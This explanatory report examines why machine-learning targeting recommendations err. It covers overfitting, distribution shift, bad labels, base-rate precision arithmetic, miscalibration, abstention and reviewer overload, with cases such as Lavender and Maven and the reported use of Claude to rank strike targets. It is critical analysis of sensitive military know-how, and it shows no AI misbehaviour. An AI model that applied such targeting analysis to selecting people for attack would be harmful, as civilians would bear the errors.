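# Errors in machine-generated military targeting recommendations: overfitting, misclassification and information overload

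## How a machine recommends a target, and how it can be wrong

Armed forces collect far more imagery, intercepted communications and other records than their analysts can examine. Over the past decade, several have started using machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, to search this material for possible targets. A targeting recommendation is the software's proposal that staff consider an object, place or person for attack. Such software is a type of decision-support system, which gathers and ranks information or proposes options while a human formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s. The early ones ran largely on decision trees that people wrote by hand, whereas developers now train models on data. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists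 China, Russia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries whose militaries use AI in targeting.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, and 13,000 after a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform. These counts don't measure how many recommendations the software made or how many were wrong.

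People disagree about whether such software makes attacks more or less accurate. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, presents both sides. Software can process more information faster than a human staff and does not tire, so a commander might learn more about the civilians near a target before striking it. But the software can also fail in ways that nobody foresaw in testing and that its users cannot detect.

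### From sensor to approval

Suppose a missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood and a satellite passes overhead. The steps that follow vary between armies. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a 2023 account by the US Army targeting officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, describes their order at one American corps, and published doctrine covers much of the rest.

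The process starts with a sensor or a record, in this case an optical or radar image. For a person, it might be a log of phone calls. Detection software then searches the whole image. In the basic design described in the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, this first pass looks only for anomalies, meaning anything that stands out, and produces a list of candidates. Many of them are clutter, things that resemble a target but aren't one, such as a hot patch of ground or an opening between two trees. If the launcher is not on the list, no later step on that image will recover it.

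A classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category, then filters out the clutter and labels what remains. It may work down a tree of categories, from vehicle to tank to a specific type of tank, and it attaches a score to its answer. The people who run the programme fix the categories in advance and include only the vehicles that interest them.

Fusion combines this result with other data, such as readings from a second sensor, intercepted radio traffic or an older report about the same wood. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they are independent. A report that an analyst wrote after seeing the first detection adds nothing to it. In the ICRC study, Holland Michel also worries that one system may merge several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output. The user would then judge only whether to rely on the system at all.

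The software tends to rank its candidates before anyone looks at them, and staff later set priorities among the targets they have confirmed. At the corps that Chabrier-Montijo describes, analysts and an artillery intelligence officer see the detections on a shared display once the software has processed the image. They check the detections against target lists and standards that the commander approved beforehand, and a digital workbench then sorts those that pass and sends them to firing units. The analysts' acceptances and rejections are also used to refine the model, so a wrongly accepted detection can become a training example.

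Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, calls a very similar check "quality control" and assigns it to intelligence staff. Validation is a separate step led by operations staff, who ask whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. In the American counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional. The commander requests it when the risk of mischaracterising a target is high or when the target may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention away from difficult cases. Other targets must still meet the command's own quality standards. If the agencies express doubt about a target, the commander's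 authority to attack it is not restricted.

Under the same American doctrine, a candidate that passes validation moves to a target list. Commands nominate targets from that list, and the joint force commander then approves a prioritised version. In NATO practice, that final list amounts to an order to engage. This process is deliberate targeting, which handles targets that staff know about in advance. Dynamic targeting handles those that turn up or become reachable during current operations, usually the present 24 hours, so staff must develop and validate an unexpected target in whatever time remains. NATO states that calling something a target does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it.

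### Images, people and text

The launcher is the simplest case because it can be recognised by its shape. Object-recognition software compares sensor images with examples that people have labelled, and an analyst can often look at the same image and reject the software's identification.

Systems that score people use data about their behaviour. Wood and colleagues describe one such system, Israel's Lavender. Most public information about it comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to that account, Lavender combines patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores. Analysts cannot check such a score against a picture, because membership of an armed group is a role that has to be inferred. The inference can be wrong, since many people who are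 not members also change address often during a war.

Language models work from text, summarising reports and, more recently, proposing points of interest. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relayed press reports that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them by importance. RUSI, however, saw the novelty mainly in the scale and pace of the operations. Outsiders cannot easily tell which part of that output came from the language model. Such tools are also hard to test. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point to demonstrations that use one chat window to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate plans and send commands to a vehicle. They expect operators to push the software past what it can do unless there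 is a defined list of tested tasks.

Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one type of system does not necessarily apply to another. For instance, a face-recognition tool may be biased by appearance, while a speech tool may mishandle a local idiom. They add that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake with different consequences.

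### Four outcomes, and what "90% accurate" can mean

Any classifier that sorts cases into targets and non-targets can produce four results.

| | The system flags it | The system does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **A real target** | True positive | False negative: a target missed |
| **Not a target** | False positive: a false alarm | True negative |

The system flags a case when its score exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but raises more false alarms, and raising it reduces both. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are therefore each nearly useless without the other. For example, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, a system that declares a target at every pixel will detect 100% of targets.

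A claim of 90% accuracy may mean that the system sorts 90% of all cases correctly. This figure depends heavily on prevalence, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. If one object in ten is a target, software that never flags anything is 90% accurate. The claim may instead mean that the system finds 90% of real targets, which leaves out false alarms. Or it may mean that the system correctly passes over 90% of non-targets, in which case its false positive rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are targets, is usually the most telling figure for people on the ground. It changes with prevalence even if the software stays the same, so precision measured on a test range full of tanks is a poor guide to precision on a road full of lorries.

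The 90% figure can also mean two other things. It may come from a test that includes only objects already known to be military and measures how often the software tells a tank from a truck or a personnel carrier. A system could do well on that test and still mistake every bus for a personnel carrier. The figure may also be the model's own score for a single case. That score is a usable probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Scores often depend on the assumption that all the categories were equally likely beforehand, which is not true on most roads.

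Measured error rates also depend on what testers decide to count. Under the textbook's approach, each project decides whether detecting the civilian version of a military truck is correct or a false alarm, and how to count a rock that sets off thirty false alarms in one second of video. The number of non-targets in an image is arbitrary, since any patch of ground could be one, so testers often report false alarms per frame or per square kilometre. To confirm a rate of one per thousand square kilometres, they would have to establish what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which is infeasible according to the chapter. The chapter's more general warning is that a test result predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data.

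### Five failures that look alike

A wrong recommendation can arise in several ways, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another. The examples below are invented.

A model overfits when it learns features peculiar to its training examples and so performs worse on new ones. For example, a model trained on thousands of photographs of the same eleven launchers could learn to recognize them by their dents and patches of fresh paint, and then miss a twelfth launcher parked beside them on the same afternoon. Developers can catch this before deployment by testing the model on examples they kept out of training.

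That test does not protect against distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. A model that recognises any launcher in summer farmland, including launchers absent from its training data, may fail in a country under snow. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston, which would not necessarily work on pictures of Russia or Germany. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports a milder case from the development of Maven, in which soldiers noticed an algorithm's performance decline as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Soldiers may not always notice such a decline. An enemy can also cause distribution shift on purpose, by using camouflage or changing its habits.

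A wrong or overbroad label is harder to see. A label is the category attached to a training example or database entry. Suppose annotators mark as "fighter" everyone who has travelled in a militia's vehicles, including a paramedic and two men who wanted a lift. The model learns that category and scores well, because the test uses the same labels. *Definitions and Performance Measures* acknowledges that the "truth" in such tests is more realistically expert opinion. The chapter mentions an identification programme with "friend or foe" in its name that counted people as identified once the system had established that they were carrying large weapons and not timber or farm tools. That would be a poor guide to who is a foe in a country where police officers and shepherds carry rifles.

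A recommendation can be wrong because a database entry is out of date, even when no model is at fault. Suppose an army lists a building as a barracks. The soldiers leave, a clinic rents the ground floor, and two years later the software correctly matches the building to its old entry. NATO divides positive identification into function and location, and in this case only the location is correct. Retraining the model would not help, because someone has to check the building again, or at least the date of the entry.

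Finally, a human can misread a correct output. For example, a house might have a score of 0.9 for the likelihood that a wanted man visited it in the past month, and an officer might take this to mean that the man is probably inside now. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, which lets through errors already in the output.

In practice, these failures combine. A vague label may do little harm until the system is used in a new region where the label fits badly, and either the label or the change of region could then fairly be blamed.

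### The human between recommendation and attack

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Such weapons, including missiles that home in on enemy radars, have existed for decades. A recommendation, by contrast, has no effect unless someone acts on it. The recognition software in the two may be identical, so, according to the ICRC study, the known weaknesses of decision-support tools can be expected to reappear in autonomous weapons. The human decision separates the two, but this difference matters only to the extent that the person deciding pays attention to the decision.

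Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Queguiner reviews in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC considers that humans must make that determination themselves, and that relying on the output of one decision-support system alone is unlikely to satisfy the law.

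Software can produce candidate targets faster than people can verify them. Information overload occurs when staff receive more material than they can examine with the care the decision needs. It is hard to detect afterwards, because overloaded staff may still approve or reject every item, and the log of approvals looks the same as if they had checked. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up. The American corps deliberately creates something like this condition in an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an Hour". According to Chabrier-Montijo, the exercise puts analysts under stress by injecting thousands of detections into a given area, and the Army Research Lab and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use the results to improve later models.

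## What theory predicts about errors and review

Simple arithmetic can predict much about how often a targeting system will err and how many of its errors a reviewer can correct. The inputs are the number of training examples, the prevalence of real targets, two error rates and the time staff have for each case. The calculations below use round figures chosen for convenience and don't describe any real system.

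### How far training results can mislead

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong of all the cases the same source could produce. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, and it is large in an overfitted model. Nobody can observe the true error directly, but probability theory provides a limit that the gap is unlikely to exceed.

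Suppose developers use n training examples to choose one model from a set of H candidates. Then, with probability at least 1 − d,

gap ≤ √[ (ln H + ln(1/d)) / 2n ]

where ln is the natural logarithm and d is the risk, which the developers choose, that the limit fails. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a University of Copenhagen textbook, proves this in two steps. For one model fixed in advance, right and wrong answers behave like tosses of a biased coin. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then puts the chance that the training error understates the true error by more than g at no more than e^(−2ng²). With H candidates, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most H times as large. Setting H × e^(−2ng²) equal to d and solving for g gives the formula.

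The more candidate models there are, the more likely it is that the selected one fits the training data by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen. The same textbook gives the extreme example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. If the candidates include every possible pattern, one of them will fit the students in the training data perfectly. Its predictions for the other students will be no better than chance, so if the training data cover at most half of the students, its expected true error is at least a quarter.

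If H = 1,000 and d = 0.05, the two logarithms are about 6.9 and 3.0. With 10,000 examples, the limit on the gap is √(9.9 / 20,000), or about 0.02, so a model with a training error of 3% probably has a true error of no more than about 5%. With 7 examples, the limit is √(9.9 / 14), or about 0.84, so as far as this formula goes, a model that made no mistakes on those seven could be wrong about most new cases. SKYNET, an American programme that scored phone records, had data on seven known couriers, according to leaked slides. Adding the records of thousands of ordinary people to such a dataset would tighten the limit on the false positive rate, but not on the share of real couriers that the system misses, because only the couriers' records help to measure that share.

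With 10,000 examples, increasing the number of candidates from one thousand to one million raises the limit only from 0.02 to 0.03, because H enters through its logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets this as a version of Occam's principle: a rule with a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by chance. Neural networks don't have short descriptions. A network with one million 32-bit parameters, which is small by current standards, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 10,000 examples, the formula then gives a limit of about 33 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The formula is therefore uninformative about large networks, which often generalise well anyway. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that bounds of this family depend on the candidates forming a "simple" class.

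Developers can avoid this with a held-out test. If they finish the model before testing it once on new examples, it counts as a single candidate and ln H is zero. With 10,000 test examples, the limit is about 0.01 however large the network is. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) cautions that the single-model formula does not automatically provide a guarantee when developers fit and evaluate the model on the same sample. Testing fifty versions and fielding the best is a milder form of the same mistake. Seldin treats this as another round of learning, in which H is fifty.

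### Why 10,000 frames may count as 288

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but military images rarely are. Consecutive frames of a drone video show almost the same scene in the same light. The public aerial dataset VisDrone contains 10,209 images, but Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) note in *Beyond the Performance Illusion* that the images come from only 288 video sequences, filmed in 14 cities.

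*Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) presents Svante Janson's version of Hoeffding's inequality for data of this kind. To apply it, one links every pair of examples that may depend on each other, sorts the examples into groups so that no two linked examples share a group, and divides n by the smallest number of groups needed. If all the frames within a clip depend on each other and the clips are equally long, that number is the number of frames per clip, so the division gives the number of clips. For VisDrone, this reduces n to about 288 and raises the limit for 1,000 candidates from 0.02 to 0.13. If clips from the same city also depend on each other, n could be as low as 14, with a limit of 0.59.

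This is a worst case, since a moving drone sometimes films something new. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a less drastic method of dividing a sequence into nearly independent blocks and counting them. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) estimates the effective sample size from how strongly successive measurements correlate, because sampling the same radar or video signal more often yields less and less new information.

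Patil and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained a small object detector on VisDrone after splitting the images at random between a training set and a validation set, which put near-duplicates on both sides. The detector scored 38.0 out of 100 on the validation images, using a standard measure of detection quality, but only 29.1 on a separate test set. When they retrained it with related images kept on the same side of the split, the validation score fell to 30.6, while the test score was 29.2. The new split made the estimate of the detector's quality more accurate but left the quality itself about the same.

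*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) examines a similar case, a system meant to recognise people's gestures to rescue drones. Its data came from six people, and a random split of the frames put all six in both the training and the test set. Accuracy was close to perfect on both. For predicting how well the system would work on a seventh person, the dataset had roughly six examples.

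### When the field differs from the training data

Seldin also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and warns that the results are not valid otherwise. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, and more data from the old source does not help. Ten million independent pictures of summer farmland would reduce the limit on the gap to less than 0.001 for summer farmland, but the error rate in snow would still be unknown.

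*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects bounds on a model's error in a new setting, but an army would struggle to estimate some of their terms. In these results, the error in the new setting is at most the sum of the error in the old setting, a measure of how far the inputs in the two settings differ, and a term for how hard it is for any single model to do well in both. The survey describes the last term as impossible to estimate. Doing so would require correct labels from the new setting, and a force that has just arrived in a region seldom has many.

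It can also be hard to notice what a model relies on. *Comparison of Classification Algorithms on MSTAR Data Using Risk-Based Empirical Statistics* (Wagenman, Thorsen and colleagues, 2009), a US Air Force study, classified radar images of military vehicles using two numerical features that summarised each image and its file. One feature accounted for 99.98% of the variation in the data, and it mainly reflected a velocity value in the file header, not the shape of the vehicle. This was not a problem there, because the study's purpose was to compare ways of setting thresholds. But a classifier built this way could do well on every test that used images from the same collection and then fail on images from another aircraft.

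### Why a system with 98% accuracy can be wrong about half of its flags

Even if none of this goes wrong and the error rates measured in testing hold in the field, a flagged case may be more likely to be false than true when real targets are rare.

Let p be the prevalence, s the share of real targets that the system detects, and f the false positive rate. Among N people there are pN targets, of whom the system flags spN. There are (1 − p)N others, of whom it flags f(1 − p)N. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

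precision = sp / [ sp + f(1 − p) ]

Bayes' rule is the general formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For example, a system might detect 90% of fighters, with a false positive rate of 2%, in a population of 1,000,000 of whom 2% are fighters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fighters** | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| **Others** | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |

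The system classifies 978,400 of the million people correctly, so it is 98% accurate. But only 18,000 of its 37,600 flags are correct, a precision of 48%.

If only 0.1% of the population are fighters, the same system flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters and 19,980 other people. Precision falls to about 4%, while accuracy goes up a little.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A flag is 45 times as likely for a fighter as for anyone else (0.90 / 0.02), so it multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 45. At 2% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:49 to 45:49. At 0.1%, they rise from 1:999 to 45:999. To reach 90% precision at 0.1% prevalence while still detecting 90% of fighters, the system would need a false positive rate of one in 10,000.

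Experience in computer security suggests how demanding that is. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), from the US Army Research Laboratory, found that most machine-learning detectors of network intrusions still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and only rarely one in a thousand. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of detecting malicious commands on computers, reports far more false alarms than expected and attributes the surplus to the rarity of real attacks. The same arithmetic applies to phone records and satellite images, although the data are different.

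People tend to overlook prevalence when they interpret a test result, which is called base-rate neglect. Earlier research found it among medical students and staff, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) investigates it among students on a machine-learning course. An officer who hears that a system has a 2% false positive rate may well conclude that 2% of the people it flags are innocent, when in the first worked case 52% are. A known remedy is to count whole people, as in the table above, instead of combining percentages.

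Systems that add up many weak signs of suspicion can also flag innocent people by chance. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 innocent people per million, because an innocent person matches five on average and some match many more. If the operators add another 1,000 indicators of the same kind and leave the threshold at 15, Pollanen's formula gives about 83,000 false flags per million. The extra data makes the list far less accurate, though operators who noticed the problem could easily fix it by raising the threshold.

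### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold means missing more fighters. Suppose the scores of fighters and of other people follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that the original threshold gives the rates in the first worked case. The table shows what happens when the staff move the threshold in the same population of one million, 2% of them fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Others flagged | Precision |
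|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower** | 19,300 | 700 | 65,500 | 23% |
| **Original** | 18,000 | 2,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| **Higher** | 12,600 | 7,400 | 1,300 | 91% |

The higher threshold removes more than 90% of the false flags but more than triples the number of fighters missed. Its 91% precision depends on the 2% prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even this threshold gives a precision of only about 32%.

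The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a wrong flag is k times as bad as a missed target, flagging a case reduces the expected harm only if the probability that it is a target exceeds k / (k + 1). For k = 1 this is 50%, and for k = 10 it is 91%. The study of malicious commands recommends accepting more false alarms to avoid missing an attack, which makes sense when a false alarm wastes an analyst's afternoon. If a false alarm could lead to the death of someone uninvolved, the same reasoning leads to a much higher threshold.

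Wagenman and colleagues apply this idea to several categories of vehicle at once. They multiply the probability of each possible confusion by a cost that commanders assign to it, and add up the results. They admit that the costs are subjective and that the mix of vehicles in the field can be extremely hard to predict, so they simulate several possible mixes and choose the threshold that minimizes the expected cost and its variability together. They also reject the assumption that a system's error rates stay the same when prevalence changes. For example, a false positive rate measured on an armoured column's route would not apply in an area with few tanks and many tractors.

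### Why confidence can stay high

Choosing a threshold in this way requires a well-calibrated model, one whose scores can be read as probabilities. Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A model that gave every person in the first worked case a 2% probability of being a fighter would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling fighters from everyone else.

A change in prevalence alone can make a model's scores miscalibrated. Suppose a model was trained on equal numbers of fighters and non-fighters, and its scores were well calibrated on that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that a person is a fighter are 9 to 1. In a population where 2% are fighters, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. Staff can correct for this if they know the true prevalence, but they usually have to guess it.

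Misplaced confidence is harder to correct when inputs are unfamiliar. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each of its categories and converts these scores into confidences that add up to 100%. If the only categories are "launcher" and "lorry", it has to label a combine harvester as one or the other. Its confidence depends on the difference between the two raw scores, which can be large even when the input is unfamiliar.

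Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network becomes highly confident about inputs far from its training data. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a linear formula in each. Moving outwards from almost any input in a fixed direction eventually leads into a final region that continues indefinitely. There the raw scores for each category grow steadily, generally at different rates, so the gap between the leading category and the others keeps widening. With two categories, a lead of 1 gives 73% confidence and a lead of 5 gives over 99%, and confidence approaches 100% as the lead grows. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues also found highly confident answers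 to meaningless noise images in their experiments.

Tests on photographs gave more mixed results. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared six model families on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 97 variants of it, most of them with artificial damage such as blur or noise. In general, models' confidence rose relative to their accuracy as the images differed more from the originals. This made older models, which were already overconfident, even more so. The newest models were underconfident on familiar images, so the shift partly cancelled their original error. That is somewhat encouraging, but an army could not rely on the two errors cancelling in a theatre where it has measured neither.

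Developers often recalibrate a model by dividing all its raw scores by a constant, which they tune on held-out examples. For one of the new models in that comparison, this cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points on familiar pictures. For another, it increased the difference by 3.4 points on the most heavily damaged pictures. Recalibrating on familiar data therefore does not ensure that a model's confidence will match its accuracy on unfamiliar data, and can make the mismatch worse.

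Some measures do improve calibration when the data change. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained on eight non-military tasks, with realistic changes such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. The best calibration came from averaging several models that had each started from a large pretrained network. But measures that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data, so developers may have to prioritize one over the other.

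### Letting the system abstain

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a model combined with a score for how far to trust each answer. If the score is below a threshold, the system abstains, and in a targeting cell the case would presumably go to an analyst. A model that is right 90% of the time could in principle be right every time it answers, if it abstained on exactly the 10% of cases that it would get wrong.

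This requires the trust score to rank right answers above wrong ones, and real scores do so imperfectly. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual forms of recalibration hardly help, because they stretch or compress the scores without changing their order. If the staff want the system to answer the top 70% of cases, it will answer almost the same cases as it did before recalibration. Some cases are also inherently ambiguous. If a launcher and a harmless object appear as identical blurred shapes, no ranking can separate them.

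Distribution shift is a deeper problem because the model may be both wrong and confident. Hein and colleagues point out that neither rejecting low-confidence predictions nor dividing the raw scores by a constant will catch the inputs in their theorem. Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have the same weakness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes methods that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, and these work only if unfamiliar inputs get low scores.

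Training can make a network less confident about inputs unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers to them, which also reduced confidence on real pictures of unrelated things. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category to the network and proves that confidence in the original categories then cannot grow without limit far from the training data. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, the US Army Research Laboratory worked with universities on networks that give high confidence scores only when they are right, and the intended uses include aided target recognition.

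*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee low error under an arbitrary shift if it must answer every case, but a method that may abstain can. Such a method uses labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled examples from the new one. An army could collect the unlabelled examples by flying over the new area. The method guarantees few errors among the new cases it answers and few refusals in the old setting, but it does not guarantee that it will answer many of the new cases. In a very different region, the system might abstain on nearly everything, which would be correct but of little use to a commander who wants targets.

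A system can also be wrong about familiar cases. In the previous section's example of the militia's vehicles, the training labels counted a paramedic as a fighter. Another paramedic with the same habits would resemble the training data, so the system would not abstain.

### What a reviewer adds

People review the cases that the system flags or refuses to decide. Suppose they examine all 37,600 flags from the first worked case, rejecting 80% of the false ones and mistakenly rejecting 5% of the true ones. They then approve the flags on 17,100 fighters and 3,920 other people, which raises precision from 48% to 81%.

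If reviewers reject only 20% of the false flags, they approve 15,680 people who are not fighters, and precision is 52%. That is barely better than the system alone, even though a human has formally approved every name. If reviewers reject the same share of true and false flags, as they would by tossing a coin, precision does not change. The experiments covered later in this report measure how often people reject bad advice.

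Good review cannot fully make up for low prevalence either. At 0.1% prevalence, the reviewers who catch 80% of false flags would approve 855 fighters and 3,996 others, a precision of 18%. Even in the better case, where precision is 81%, nearly 4,000 people remain wrongly on the list. What happens to them depends on the later steps of targeting.

The strict reviewers in this example reject 44% of all flags and the lenient ones 13%. An outsider who knew only the rejection rate could judge the review from it if an independent check had measured how many of the system's flags were false. If about half were false, a rejection rate of 13% would show that reviewers were approving most of the false flags, even if every rejection was correct. Without such a check, a low rejection rate could equally mean that few of the flags were false.

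How strict reviewers can be depends partly on the time they have. An anonymous Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that review took 20 seconds for each of Lavender's recommendations. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes 5.6 hours at that rate and 500 hours at 30 minutes each.

One person can therefore do the quick reviews in a working day, whereas the slow ones take fifty people working ten-hour shifts. Reviewing all 37,600 flags would take about 209 hours at the quick pace and 18,800 hours at the slow one. Suppose a cell receives 1,000 recommendations a day and has ten reviewers who each work ten hours. They can spend six minutes on each recommendation. If they spend thirty, they will finish 200 and leave 800 for the next day, when another 1,000 arrive. The cell can hire more people, raise the threshold, let the queue grow or check less carefully, but only checking less carefully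 requires no one's permission and is invisible from outside.

The arithmetic doesn't show how much the extra minutes improve accuracy, and a longer review isn't necessarily more careful. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a supposed tank is a bus, but not to find out whether a man still belongs to an armed group. If the file contains no independent evidence, thirty minutes might not be enough for that either. Stadelmann, in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argues that a person who verifies a model's result must be able to do so independently. Citing psychological research, he adds that people whose only role is to oversee a system become bored and start approving its results mechanically.

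### Errors that come together

All these calculations apply average error rates to everyone. Suppose that 5% of the non-fighters in the first worked case, perhaps taxi drivers and medics, have a false positive rate of 20%, and that the rate for everyone else is just over 1%. The average is still 2% and the system still produces 19,600 false flags, but half of them now fall on 49,000 people. Patil and colleagues call the general problem "hidden stratification", a term from medical imaging for failures in a small group that a good overall score conceals. A random test sample may contain too few taxi drivers for anyone to notice their higher false positive rate.

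Errors also tend to share causes. Stadelmann gives the example of a model that inspects large objects in 30 separate image patches and gets 5% of the patches wrong. If the errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake on 78.5% of the objects. If they are perfectly dependent, because the same bad lighting spoils every patch of an object, it makes mistakes on only 5% of the objects but gets all 30 patches wrong on each of them. The average number of wrong patches is the same in both cases.

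In targeting, a wrong label or a new type of terrain can produce hundreds of false flags at once in the same district. Pollanen's calculation assumes that different people's matches are independent, which would not be true of a large gathering. It also assumes that the indicators for one person are independent, which can just as easily be false. A family that flees its home may change its address, phone and daily contacts in the same week, and so match several indicators for a single innocent reason. Innocent people will therefore match a very high number of indicators more often than the formula predicts.

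The dependence that matters most may be between the machine and its reviewer. The system wrongly flags people because they resemble targets, and a reviewer who looks at the same evidence may see the same resemblance. Adding a second reviewer raises a similar problem. If the second reviewer rejects 80% of the remaining false flags and 5% of the true ones, independently of the first, precision in the worked case rises from 81% to 95%. But precision may hardly rise if the second reviewer sees the same evidence along with the first reviewer's approval.

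## Laboratory tests of target recognition in images

In a popular story about machine learning, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted all its photographs correctly, including those the researchers had kept out of training, but did no better than chance on a new set. Someone then noticed that the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather rather than the tanks.

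Nobody has found a report of the experiment in which a neural network supposedly learned to detect tanks but had instead learned some incidental difference between the photographs. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they disagree on almost every detail. The philosophers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published a version in 1992, put the tanks in the sunny pictures. In 2011 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. Other versions involve morning and afternoon shadows, plywood tanks, or robot tanks in the 1991 Gulf War that fired wildly on hazy days, and one person remembers hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons. The few versions that cite a source cite another retelling. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", while Hubert Dreyfus's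 book of the same year repeats it almost word for word without that warning. The AI Incident Database lists the story as Incident 293, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, and attaches Branwen's article, which concludes that the experiment probably never happened.

The story probably began with a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks in pictures, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk may have been about work that Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall published in 1964. Their method removed absolute brightness from aerial photographs, so it probably could not have made this mistake. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports, which may be why nobody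 corrected the rumour.

Branwen accepts that models learn accidental features of their data, but argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now standardise the brightness of images, vary them at random during training and start from networks already trained on a million or more photographs. In documented cases, models also tend to lose only part of their accuracy. In a 2011 comparison that Branwen cites, a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another. But experiments with radar images show that a network can still learn to rely on the ground around a tank even when developers take the usual precautions.

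### Recognising a tank by the ground around it

Most of these experiments use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of radar images of military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced it in 1995 and 1996. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes an aircraft receives from different positions into one picture. SAR works at night and in any weather. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies on recognising targets in SAR images still rely on MSTAR.

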